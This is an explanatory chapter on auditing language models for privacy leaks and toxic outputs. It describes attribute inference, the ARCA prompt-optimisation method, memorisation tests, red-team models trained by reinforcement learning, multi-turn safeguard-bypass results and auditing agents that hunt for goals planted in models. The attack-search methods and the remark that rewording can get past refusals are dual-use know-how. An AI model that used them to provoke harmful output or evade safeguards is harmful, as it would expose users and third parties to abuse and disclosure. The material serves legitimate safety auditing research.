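A model can also disclose private information that appears in no document. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a short comment about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, the price of karak (a sweet, milky tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer names no country or age, but the place name, the tea and the price all point to Qatar, and a schoolchild in 2010 would now be about 30. A remark about the time of an Islamic prayer suggests the writer's religion.

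Makhlouf and colleagues also infer that the writer is a man because the writer stops for tea and snacks by the road. That detail is much weaker evidence, and a model that produces the same inference is repeating a stereotype.

None of the detectors above would catch this, because the comment contains no identifier and a reply of "Doha" is only the name of a city. An auditor has to test for this ability separately, by giving the model texts by people whose attributes are known and asking it to guess those attributes. Staab and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023, and Makhlouf and colleagues repeated it on ten open models with 525 synthetic conversations. Since the people in those conversations don't exist, a model can't have memorised their details, so a correct answer has to come from the clues or from luck.

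Luck can account for many of the correct answers. The test accepted any age within five years of the truth. If the authors' ages were spread evenly from 20 to 60, a model that always answered "40" would be right 27% of the time without reading the text. An accuracy figure is therefore informative only when compared with the score from such guessing.

Newer models generally inferred more. Alibaba's Qwen3 models did better than Meta's much older Llama 2 models, and within both families the larger model beat the smaller. Across families, size did not reliably predict performance, since Google's Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. This last result needs some caution because Gemma-4-12B also marked the free-text answers, including its own.

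The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the test doesn't directly measure how leading commercial models behave. Given the trend, they are probably at least as good at picking up clues, although they may refuse more often when asked to profile a stranger. An auditor should record refusals and wrong guesses separately, because rewording the prompt may get past a refusal but won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

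Whether an inference is a breach again depends on the setting. A user who pastes in her own post and asks what it reveals about her gets a useful warning. If her landlord pastes in the same post and asks about her religion, the model should not answer, even if its guess would be wrong.

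## Searching for prompts by optimisation

Once an auditor has a way to score completions, a computer can search for prompts that lead to high scores. It starts with a random prompt, changes one token at a time, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to the target behaviour. Jones and colleagues built a method of this kind called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). It can find prompts that no tester would think of, but it needs white-box access, and many of the prompts it finds are close to gibberish.

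### The search as a mathematical problem

Let *x* be a prompt, *o* an output, and f(x) the model's greedy completion of *x*. The auditing objective φ(x, o) is a number that is higher the better the pair matches the audit target. The auditor wants to solve:

maximise φ(x, o) over all *x* and *o*, subject to f(x) = o

Without the condition f(x) = o, the computer could pair any innocent prompt with any insult, whether or not the model would ever write it. Changing the audit target only means writing a new objective, as in these three examples from Jones and colleagues:

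| Audit target | Auditing objective φ(x, o) |
|---|---|
| The model writes one particular string *o\** | 1 if o = o\*, otherwise 0 |
| A harmless prompt about a named person gets an abusive completion | StartsWith(x, name) + NotToxic(x) + Toxic(x, o) |
| A French prompt gets an English completion | French(x) + English(o) |

The condition is hard to search with because it is all or nothing. If a prompt doesn't produce *o*, the failure gives no hint about which change would help. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a term that rewards prompts for making *o* more likely:

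maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The weight λ sets how much the output's probability counts relative to the objective. A change that raises the probability of an insult from one in a million to one in a thousand now improves the score, even though the model's greedy completion is still harmless.

If p(*o* | *x*) is above 0.5, *o* must be the greedy completion. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *o*, so each token's probability must also be above 0.5, which makes it the most likely choice at its step. In practice, the greedy completion often matches *o* even when p(*o* | *x*) is much lower.

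A computer can search over both the prompt and its completion, *o*. It could search over prompts alone, since each prompt has only one greedy completion, but the score would barely move because most changes to a prompt leave the completion harmless. Changing *o* as well lets the computer choose an insult first and then look for a prompt that makes it likely. This helps most with rare behaviours, because nearly every prompt scores badly on them.

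### How ARCA works

ARCA goes through these steps:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. Choose one position in either of them, and keep all the other tokens fixed.
3. Estimate the score that every token in the vocabulary would get in that position.
4. Compute the exact score for the *k* tokens with the highest estimates.
5. Put the best of those *k* tokens in the position.
6. Repeat with the next position, until f(x) = o and φ passes a chosen threshold, or until the search runs out of rounds.

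The estimate in step 3 avoids most of the computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring every token exactly would take about 50,000 runs of the model for each replacement.

Suppose ARCA is replacing token *i* of an output that is *n* tokens long, and *v* is a candidate. The log-probability of the output splits into two parts:

log p(o₁…oᵢ₋₁, v, oᵢ₊₁…oₙ | x) = log p(o₁…oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁…oₙ | x, o₁…oᵢ₋₁, v)

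The first part measures how likely *v* is, given the text before it. A single run of the model gives this exactly for every candidate, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The second part measures how likely the rest of the output is once *v* is in place. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for each candidate, so ARCA estimates it and φ from gradients.

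A language model represents each token *v* as a list of numbers, called its embedding, e(v). The gradient of a score at token *w* shows how the score would change if the numbers in e(w) changed slightly. For a score *g*, this gives an estimate for any other token:

g(v) ≈ g(w) + (e(v) − e(w)) · ∇g(w)

An estimate based on the gradient at one token is accurate for nearby tokens but poor for those further away. ARCA computes the gradient at several randomly chosen tokens and averages the estimates, so the result depends less on any one starting point.

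Earlier methods estimated the entire score from one gradient, taken at the current token. This works badly when the output can change too, because the gradient at an output token reflects only how the token affects the text after it, not how well it follows the text before it. At the last output token there is no later text, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero and can't guide the choice of token. ARCA avoids this problem by computing exactly how well a candidate token follows the text before it. Prompt tokens have no such term, so for them ARCA uses only the averaged gradients followed by exact scoring.

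Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients and scored 32 candidates exactly for each token replacement, over at most 50 rounds. A search for a three-token prompt and a two-token output therefore requires at most 50 × 5 × 32 = 8,000 exact scores. Trying every combination of five tokens would require about 3 × 10²³.

### A toy example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six words ("a", "the", "boss", "friend", "genius" and "fool"), and every prompt has the form "My … is". The auditor wants a two-word output that contains "fool". The objective φ is 5 if "fool" is in the output but not in the prompt, and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. The search starts with the prompt "My friend is" and the output "the genius".

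This example starts with the second word of the output. After "My friend is the", the model gives "genius" a probability of 50% and "fool" 2%. The probability of "the" is the same for both, so the scores here leave it out. "Genius" scores 0 + log 0.5 = −0.7, and "fool" scores 5 + log 0.02 = 1.1. The other words score lower than "fool", so the output becomes "the fool".

Now take the first word of the output. Every candidate gets the same 5 points from φ, so only the log-probabilities matter. With *k* = 2, ARCA computes exact totals for the two candidates with the highest estimates:

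| Candidate | Log-probability of the candidate (exact) | Log-probability of "fool" after it (estimated) | Estimated total | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.8 | −5.5 |
| a | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| genius | −2.3 | −4.0 | −6.3 | – |
| boss | −3.0 | −3.5 | −6.5 | – |
| fool | −4.6 | −3.0 | −7.6 | – |
| friend | −3.2 | −4.5 | −7.7 | – |

The estimates wrongly rank "the" first, but the exact scores correct this, and the output becomes "a fool". The search isn't finished, because the greedy completion of "My friend is" is still "a genius". After "My friend is a", the model gives "genius" a 70% probability and "fool" only 20%.

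Finally, ARCA tries other words in the prompt. With "boss", the model gives "a" a probability of 60% and then, after "a", gives "fool" 55%, so the probability of "a fool" rises from 12% to 33%. Each word is now the most likely choice at its step, so the greedy completion of "My boss is" is "a fool", and the search stops.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on two models that are now obsolete: a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021.

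The main test was a search for prompts that would produce particular toxic strings. The targets were very short comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, taken from a set of 1.8 million comments on online articles. There were 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. The prompts were two to eight tokens long and could not share tokens with the target, which ruled out simple copying.

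The ARCA paper compares its method with two older ones, AutoPrompt and GBDA. Like ARCA, AutoPrompt replaces one token at a time, but it uses a single gradient for the whole score. GBDA assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, adjusts them gradually, and takes the most likely tokens at the end.

All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token targets. Some targets may have been impossible, because not every string is the greedy completion of some prompt. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised success rate, which excludes targets for which no run of any method found a prompt. On GPT-2, ARCA's normalised rate for three-token targets was 58%, against 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This comparison is fair, but it overstates the reliability of all three methods, because it also excludes any target that was possible but too hard for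 all of them.

They also searched for prompts that would produce the names of the 100 US senators then in office:

| Model and allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| GPT-2, lower case only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, lower case only | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

Some of the prompts revealed errors, such as linking a senator to the wrong state or to a job he no longer held. When ARCA found a prompt for a toxic string, it took about 2 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the string's length.

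In the most useful test for an auditor, the algorithm had to find both a harmless prompt and any toxic completion of it. ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models, while AutoPrompt never did. AutoPrompt lacks the part of ARCA's score that is computed exactly, so it can't consider the preceding text when it changes an output token. When the output is fixed in advance, that part makes no difference, and ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt comes from averaging the gradients.

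ARCA also found French and German prompts with English completions, while AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often at this task than at finding toxic completions.

### When the optimiser fools the classifier

Jones and colleagues found that maximising a toxicity classifier's score for the whole text didn't work for the test with harmless prompts, because the search returned text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic.

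Any powerful search is likely to find harmless texts that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Suppose the classifier makes this mistake on one harmless text in a million. An auditor who scores a thousand ordinary completions will probably not see one. A search that scores many thousands of odd combinations, and keeps whatever scores highest, may find one before it finds a real insult.

They therefore used a much simpler score. They ran the Detoxify classifier on each token by itself to get a probability t(w) that the token is toxic, and added up the logarithms:

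φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − t(xᵢ)) + Σ log t(oᵢ)

The score is high when the prompt's words are harmless and the output's words are toxic. Each word's score doesn't depend on its neighbours, so no strange combination of harmless words can get a high toxicity score. The search can also look up the scores in a table, which makes it faster. A pair counted as a success if every token in the prompt had a below 1% probability of being toxic and at least one token in the output had an above 50% probability.

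Like a word list, this score misses abuse made of harmless words, such as "people like you belong in a zoo", and it might count "kill the lights" as toxic. It can also pass suggestive prompts as harmless. Several published prompts contain words with criminal or sexual associations that pass the 1% test individually. These prompts hint at the kind of completion that follows, so the completions are less surprising than the success rate suggests.

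Checking the results afterwards would remove false alarms, but it would not find insults made of harmless words, because the search would not have been optimising for them.

### Unnatural prompts and transfer to other models

Even when the output is genuinely toxic, the prompt may be one that nobody would type. A random sample of GPT-J's prompts included "try installing little", for example. To get more readable prompts, Jones and colleagues fixed the opening words and added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to the objective:

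(1/(m − 1)) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), summed over *i* from 2 to *m*

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the prompt. This favours prompts that are likely under the model. One result was "call bullies cattle bc", which GPT-2 completed with "they are cowards".

Even without this extra term, prompts for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, judged by the probabilities a version of GPT-3 gave them. The researchers hoped this trend would continue with better models, but two models are not enough to establish it. An auditor who needs ordinary conversational prompts can instead have another language model write them, though this gives less direct control over the output.

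To see whether the prompts would work on a model not used in the search, the researchers tested GPT-3 on 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments. Four produced exactly the same output as with GPT-2, and half produced the same first token. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21 of them toxic.

This suggests that an auditor can sometimes search on an open model and use the results to test a closed one. But the experiment had no comparison group, so we don't know how often GPT-3 would have produced toxic text from other short, broken prompts. The experiment's prompts also came from the test with fixed targets, which didn't require the prompt to be harmless. A random sample of such prompts for GPT-2 contains several swear words and insults, so some of the 21 toxic outputs may just have continued abuse already in the prompt.

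### What the search can't establish

ARCA can miss a failure by getting stuck on a poor combination of tokens, and Jones and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to prove that a failure is absent. The auditor also has to choose the lengths of the prompt and output beforehand, so a search for three-token outputs will not find a five-token insult. A failure that develops over a long conversation may not fit into one prompt and one output.

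The condition f(x) = o also restricts the search to greedy completions, so it would miss the insult in the ladder example. Because most chatbots sample their replies, a model could pass a perfect search of this kind and still insult people regularly. An auditor could drop the condition and search with only the log-probability term, to find prompts that make an insult relatively likely even if it isn't the most likely completion.

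Because ARCA needs gradients, an outside auditor with only black-box access can't run it on a commercial model.

Jones and colleagues name leaks of private information as a reason for auditing, but they did not search for private data in any of their experiments. They came closest in the test with senators, where they searched only for the names of public figures. An auditor could write an objective that rewards any output in the format of a Social Security number, but the search would probably return prompts that make the model invent numbers. The auditor could instead search for a real number known to be in the training data, but finding a prompt that produces it would not show that the model had memorised it.

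### Why finding a known string doesn't prove memorisation

The search shapes the prompt around the target, so the information can come from the prompt instead of the model. In the simplest case, the prompt contains the target and tells the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave such prompts to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public. It repeated passages from its training data at the same rate as other passages (3,000 of each).

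Banning tokens shared by the prompt and the output, as in ARCA's main tests, stops plain copying, but a model might still produce a phone number it had never seen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴ possible three-token prompts and only 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit phone numbers, so one of those prompts might produce a particular number by chance.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test based on the length of the prompt. If a prompt much shorter than the target is enough to produce it, they argue, the rest of the information must be stored in the model. They define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a string *y* for a model *M* as:

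ACR(M, y) = length of *y* / length of the shortest prompt whose greedy completion is *y*

Both lengths are in tokens. A 20-token sentence has a ratio of 4 if its shortest prompt is five tokens long, and 0.8 if its shortest prompt is 25 tokens long. The researchers count a string from the training data as memorised if its ratio is above 1, though they accept that a court or regulator might choose a stricter threshold.

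The search for a short prompt starts with five random tokens and, like ARCA, uses gradients to choose replacements. If the model produces the target string exactly, the search restarts with one token fewer. Otherwise, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. For smaller models, this takes from a few minutes to about ten hours per string on one graphics processor. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio of target length to prompt length could be too low but not too high. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the string.

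### How well the compression ratio works

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the measure on several kinds of text, using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Type of text | Share counted as memorised |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0% |
| News sentences from after the model's training | 0% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data | Some |
| 100 famous quotations | 47% |
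| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% |

The result for random tokens was almost certain in advance, whatever the model had learned. There are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, and each prompt has only one greedy completion, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The news sentences are a better check because ordinary English is much more predictable than random tokens.

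The result for paraphrases is harder to interpret. The researchers take the fall from 47% to 11% as a sign that the ratio measures memory of exact wording. But if the paraphrased sentences weren't in the training data, none of them should count as memorised. The 11% may include paraphrases that stayed very close to the original quotations, or the test may sometimes give false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues have since found a clear false alarm. They repeated the search on a well-known quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, and found a prompt shorter than the quotation. They then did the same for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The model cannot have seen this remark in training, so a ratio above 1 isn't proof of memorisation, though one example doesn't show how often such false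 alarms occur.

Private data may be especially prone to false alarms because the ratio counts tokens rather than information. Each prompt token is chosen from about 50,000 options, while each digit has only ten. If a model splits a ten-digit number into ten tokens and a three-token prompt produces it by chance, the ratio is 3.3. This counting argument doesn't show that a search would find such a prompt, but it suggests that a threshold of 1 is too low for phone numbers. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with predictable text. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 would have a very high ratio because a short request to count can produce them, even if the model hasn't memorised the list.

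Cooper and colleagues recommend comparing the target with similar text that was not in the training data. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has memorised Dana Whitlock's address. The auditor could make up 99 addresses in the same style, check that none is in the training data, and run the same search on all 100. If *N* is the number of comparison texts, the result is:

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high as the target) / (N + 1)

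If Dana's address has a higher ratio than all 99 others, *p* is 1/100. An address no different from the made-up ones would do this well at most 1% of the time. However, the made-up addresses need to be similar to hers. If Dana lives on a famous street and the made-up streets are obscure, her address may score higher for that reason alone. Running the search 100 times could also take weeks on one processor in the worst case. Even if her address doesn't stand out, the model may have memorised it in a way this search doesn't reveal.

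The compression ratio can be more useful for checking whether a developer has removed something from a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of training to forget, the model could no longer reproduce any of those answers exactly when asked, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them. A developer who tested only the original questions would have wrongly concluded that the data was gone, which matters if the data belongs to a real person who has asked for its removal.

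### Newer optimisers

Search methods have improved since 2023, mostly because of research on getting past models' safeguards. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 methods under the same compute limit on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Newer gradient-based methods did best, and methods like GBDA did worse. One method that used no gradients did about as well as the most common gradient-based one.

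That last result could help auditors who don't have a model's weights. But every method in the comparison had grey-box access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which most commercial developers don't offer. The comparison also fixed the target reply in advance, so it doesn't show whether newer methods are better than ARCA at searching for prompts and outputs together.

A better optimiser can raise the measured compression ratio by finding a shorter prompt for the same string, even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor who compares two models, or one model before and after an attempt to remove data, therefore has to use the same optimiser and the same amount of compute for both.

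## Generating test conversations with another language model

ARCA needs a model's weights, and it often finds prompts that nobody would type. An auditor can avoid both problems by having another language model write the prompts. This red-team model writes ordinary questions, and the auditor needs only the target's replies, so the method also works on commercial chatbots. Its main weakness is that a red-team model trained to get bad replies tends to settle on one kind of question that works.

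### The basic loop

Perez and colleagues tested the method on the Gopher chatbot in 2022. It has three steps:

1. The red-team model writes a question.
2. The target model replies.
3. A classifier or pattern matcher flags the reply if it matches the audit target.

Gopher itself served as the red-team model. The researchers gave it the words "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, let it continue, and cut the text after the first question mark. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, then scored every reply to these questions for offensiveness. It flagged 18,444 replies, the 3.7% mentioned earlier.

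Most of the questions were small talk about work, school, family or hobbies, and the classifier rated only 2.3% of them as offensive. The chatbot answered one question, about what advice it would give to somebody travelling back in time, by calling the user an idiot for asking an AI.

The flagged replies also helped identify what to fix. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data, so the developers could remove it before training the next model.

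### Four ways to write the questions

The researchers call this first method zero-shot generation, because the red-team model sees no examples. They compared it with three others.

In few-shot generation, the red-team model's prompt included five earlier questions. The researchers picked each one with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where *r* is the offensiveness score of the reply it got. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

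In supervised learning, the red-team model was fine-tuned on the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies. Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model. The model wrote new questions, received a reward of −log(1 − r) for each, and became more likely to write the kinds that earned high rewards.

The table compares the questions these methods generate with 2,598 opening questions written by people paid to provoke chatbots. The last column measures how much wording the questions share, so a lower number means more variety.

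| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
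| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The penalty discourages the red-team model from drifting away from the model it started as. Without it, training would favour whichever question earned the highest reward. The researchers measured the drift by KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the next token move apart. If α is the weight of the penalty, training minimises:

α × KL divergence + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

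Small changes in α can have large effects. In a simplified version of this problem, the best balance between reward and penalty is to write each question *x* with a probability proportional to:

p₀(x) × e^(R(x) × (1 − α)/α)

Here p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing the question and R(x) is its reward. Suppose one question in 1,000 from the starting model is about being invisible. Replies to those questions score 0.95, which gives a reward of about 3, and replies to all other questions score 0. Invisibility questions would rise to 8% of the total with α at 0.4, and to 52% with α at 0.3.

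The experiment showed a similar pattern at 0.3, where 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The hit rate above 40% therefore mostly showed that one kind of question worked very well.

### How the questions compare with people's

At a penalty of 0.4, reinforcement learning produced questions that were about as varied as the human-written ones and drew offensive replies about as often. A much smaller red-team model, with 7 billion parameters, did better with few-shot generation. In one setting, its questions drew offensive replies 11.4% of the time, about as often as the human-written ones, and shared less wording with one another (32.8).

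People and models also found different failures. More than a third of the questions people wrote were themselves offensive, while the models more often got offensive replies to polite questions. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human conversations. Some may be missing only because the human collection was smaller.

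The comparison also covers only opening questions. People who plan to provoke a chatbot over several turns may save their best attempts for later, so the 11.7% could understate how often they can succeed.

### Private data from the same chatbot

Perez and colleagues also found that 1,709 of the 500,000 replies contained 13 consecutive words that appeared in the training data. In 821 of these, the matching text appeared in the training data only once. Some replies answered questions that asked for a quotation, but one copied a blogger's list of favourite books. The count includes text that isn't private, such as famous quotations, so it measures repetition of training text rather than private-information outputs.

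To look for contact details, they changed the red-team model's opening words to "List of questions that inquire about a person's phone number", and did the same for other kinds of data. They generated 100,000 questions for each kind and searched the replies for strings in the right format:

| Type of data | Replies containing it | Different strings | Found in training data | Found there exactly once |
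|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | – |

About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention or poison control. Giving out a helpline number is often useful, but the chatbot sometimes gave one in the wrong context. The 749 email addresses included some that were obviously examples, such as john.smith@gmail.com, as well as real people's addresses.

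Using the same model to generate and answer the questions may have helped. One successful question was about the email address of a particular organisation, which the red-team model could name because it was trained on the same text as the target. An outside auditor using a different model might never think to ask about that organisation.

### Rewarding new questions

A stronger penalty is a crude way to get variety, because it holds the red-team model close to a starting model that may be bad at provoking anyone. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead reward the model for questions unlike those it has already written. They maximise:

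toxicity of the reply − β × KL divergence + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × new wording + λ₃ × new meaning

The wording term compares short runs of words in a new question with those in all earlier questions. The meaning term compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A question about invisibility would receive a full reward the first time and less with every repeat.

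In the first test, the red-team model added a few words to part of a film review and GPT-2 continued the text. Training with curiosity rewards produced about as many toxic completions as ordinary reinforcement learning, from much more varied prompts. It also increased the share of prompts that drew toxic replies from two models trained to follow instructions. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more random sampling did as well on both toxicity and prompt variety. Rewarding varied replies instead of varied prompts also worked less well, perhaps because old prompts can still produce new replies.

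The researchers then tested Llama 2 7B chat, for which Meta had reported no toxic replies on an existing test set. They found 196 prompts whose replies their classifier marked as toxic. But the four examples in the main text are weak evidence of toxicity. The highest-scoring reply, at 94%, is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor. Another, which claims that a Chinese cook has no personal life, is arguably demeaning. The other two are only odd. As with ARCA, the search seems to have found some of the classifier's mistakes along with any real failures.

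Another way to get variety is to decide in advance what kinds of prompts to search for. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) sets up a grid in which, for example, each row is a category of harm and each column is a style of attack. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, in each round the method picks a stored prompt and a target cell, then tries to adapt the prompt to that cell. A prompt that works for one kind of crime may work for another after a small change.

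The grid keeps one successful prompt from dominating the search, but somebody has to choose the categories. If "insults to the user" isn't among them, the search won't target insults. According to *Rainbow Teaming*, the method is also less likely to find prompts for a very specific behaviour, such as writing a fake news article about one public figure. It is therefore a poor way to check whether a model gives out Dana Whitlock's address.

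Each cell normally stores a single prompt. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several, and found 10,418 different prompts for one model where the older method found 100. Its attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on average across 12 models on HarmBench. HarmBench is a general set of harmful requests, so this success rate doesn't show how often the method would find toxic or private-information outputs.

### Working backwards from the behaviour

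The methods so far mostly try many questions and keep the ones that work. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train an investigator model to work backwards from a description of a behaviour to a prompt that should cause it. They developed the model with the research lab Transluce.

The investigator model first learns to predict prompts from replies, using ordinary prompts and the target model's replies to them. It then writes several prompts for each desired reply, and training favours those that make the target more likely to give that reply. For a behaviour described in words, one model writes a reply that fits the description, and another looks for a prompt that leads to that reply.

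The investigator soon learned to tell the target to repeat the desired text, which does not show what the target has memorised. Li and colleagues therefore ran further rounds of training that penalised the prompts favoured in earlier rounds. In a test on ordinary web text, combining the rounds raised a measure of variety from 0.40 to 1.43, and the best prompts also became more effective.

The test closest to toxicity used 574 harmful strings, including threats to kill or hack somebody. With 25 attempts per string, the investigator model got Llama 3.1 8B to produce the exact string in 98.8% of cases. The same prompts worked for 75.8% of strings on a larger Llama model, and for about 9% to 12% on the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are of little use for judging the danger to users, because a person who tells a chatbot to repeat a threat isn't really being threatened.

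Li and colleagues also elicited false beliefs 85% of the time and signs of disturbed behaviour listed in a psychiatric manual 81% of the time. None of their five tasks involved personal data.

An investigator learns slowly when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every prompt earns nothing. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, the speaker describes a remedy called the propensity bound. It uses replies from a second "proposal" model to give the investigator a smoother reward. The general idea is easiest to see from a standard inequality. Let p(y | x) be the target's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x*, q(y) the proposal model's probability of writing it, and s(y) a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the audit target. Then:

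log Σ p(y | x) s(y) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) + log s(y) − log q(y)] over replies drawn from *q*

If *s* is the chance that a reply counts as a failure, the left side is the log of the elicitation probability. In the ladder example, a proposal model that always wrote "an idiot" would immediately give a value of log 0.001. If a new prompt raised the insult's probability from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the reward would also rise, even though ten sampled replies would still have a 90% chance of containing no insult. However, the auditor needs grey-box access to the target's probabilities. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which carries Transluce's own summary, mentions only models with public weights, such as Llama and Qwen.

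### Whole conversations

Some failures appear only after several turns. Perez and colleagues had their red-team model play a user who tries to provoke the chatbot subtly, for up to eight turns on each side. They generated 4,000 conversations with each method. With every provoking method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if earlier replies had been, which is a good reason for a product to end such conversations early.

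That red-team model did not learn from its failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one over several turns. At first it repeated the same message every turn, so the researchers penalised repeated wording and made the model write down a strategy before each message. With a few thousand queries, methods that learned from the target model's replies made it back down from a correct answer 45% of the time on average, lose track of earlier information 19% of the time, and bypass its safeguards 77% of the time. None of these tasks specifically measures insults or disclosures of personal data.

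Auditing agents also decide for themselves what to investigate. Anthropic's Petri and Bloom run whole multi-turn audits, and Skapars and Manino used Bloom for their goblin test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three other agents that helped audit Anthropic's Claude 4 models. One of them can chat with the target, analyse data and inspect the target's internal values. In one case it hypothesised that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this.

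The same agent also played an "auditing game", in which it had to discover a goal that researchers had trained into a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it succeeded in only 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. One agent's failure to find anything is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

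*AuditBench* (2026) accounts for this variability by running its agent 16 times for each target and set of tools. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, can write the opening of the target's reply, which may draw out things the target would normally avoid. But *AuditBench* also uses models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, and an agent that finds those won't necessarily find abuse that a model picked up from web text. Neither project updates the 2022 counts of phone numbers and email addresses.

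### Using the target to provoke itself

Dutta and colleagues repeatedly asked PaLM 2 to make its own text more toxic, so they needed no separate red-team model. Each run started with the statement that a group of people were nice or not nice.

The test covered 193 nationalities, 1,023 ethnic groups and 50 religions, each with two opening sentences and 30 combinations of sampling settings, for a total of 75,960 runs. PaLM 2 produced a more toxic version at least once in 70,477 runs (93%), and the average run produced 5.1 such versions. PaLM 2 blocked the first request 23.8% of the time for religions but only 5.4% for ethnic groups. A test that covered only the major religions would have made PaLM 2's safeguards look much stronger.

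The runs also revealed attacks on groups that the researchers had not named, which a fixed list of groups could not have shown. PaLM 2 often added attacks on women and immigrants, although neither was among the 1,266 groups.

Dutta and colleagues asked PaLM 2 directly for toxic text and set its filters to their weakest level. Their results show how easily someone could use the model to produce hate speech, but give little evidence of how often it would insult an ordinary user. Nine other models also produced such text, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted these requests.

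### Blind spots in the questions and the judge

A red-team model generates questions about some topics more often than others, and a larger sample only partly makes up for this. Suppose one question in 100,000 is about a particular minority. Half a million questions would then include about five on that minority. If the target model answered such questions offensively 10% of the time, the chance of finding even one offensive answer would be only about 41%. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend looking at small groups of failures as well as large ones, and writing separate prompts for topics that matter.

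The red-team model also generated 10,000 suggestions of groups that the chatbot might treat unfairly. These included some groups that people might have overlooked, but also gnomes and people who like brunch. The suggestions can extend an auditor's list of groups, but someone still has to check them.

An audit misses more failures when the judge and the red-team model have the same blind spots. If neither recognises a coded insult, the red-team model will not learn to provoke it, and the judge will not flag it when it appears by chance. In the 2022 experiment, the red-team model, the target and the classifier were all versions of Gopher. In Li and colleagues' tests of false beliefs and disturbed behaviour, the target and the judge were the same Llama model. Using a judge from another model family would reduce the risk, though different models often make the same mistakes.

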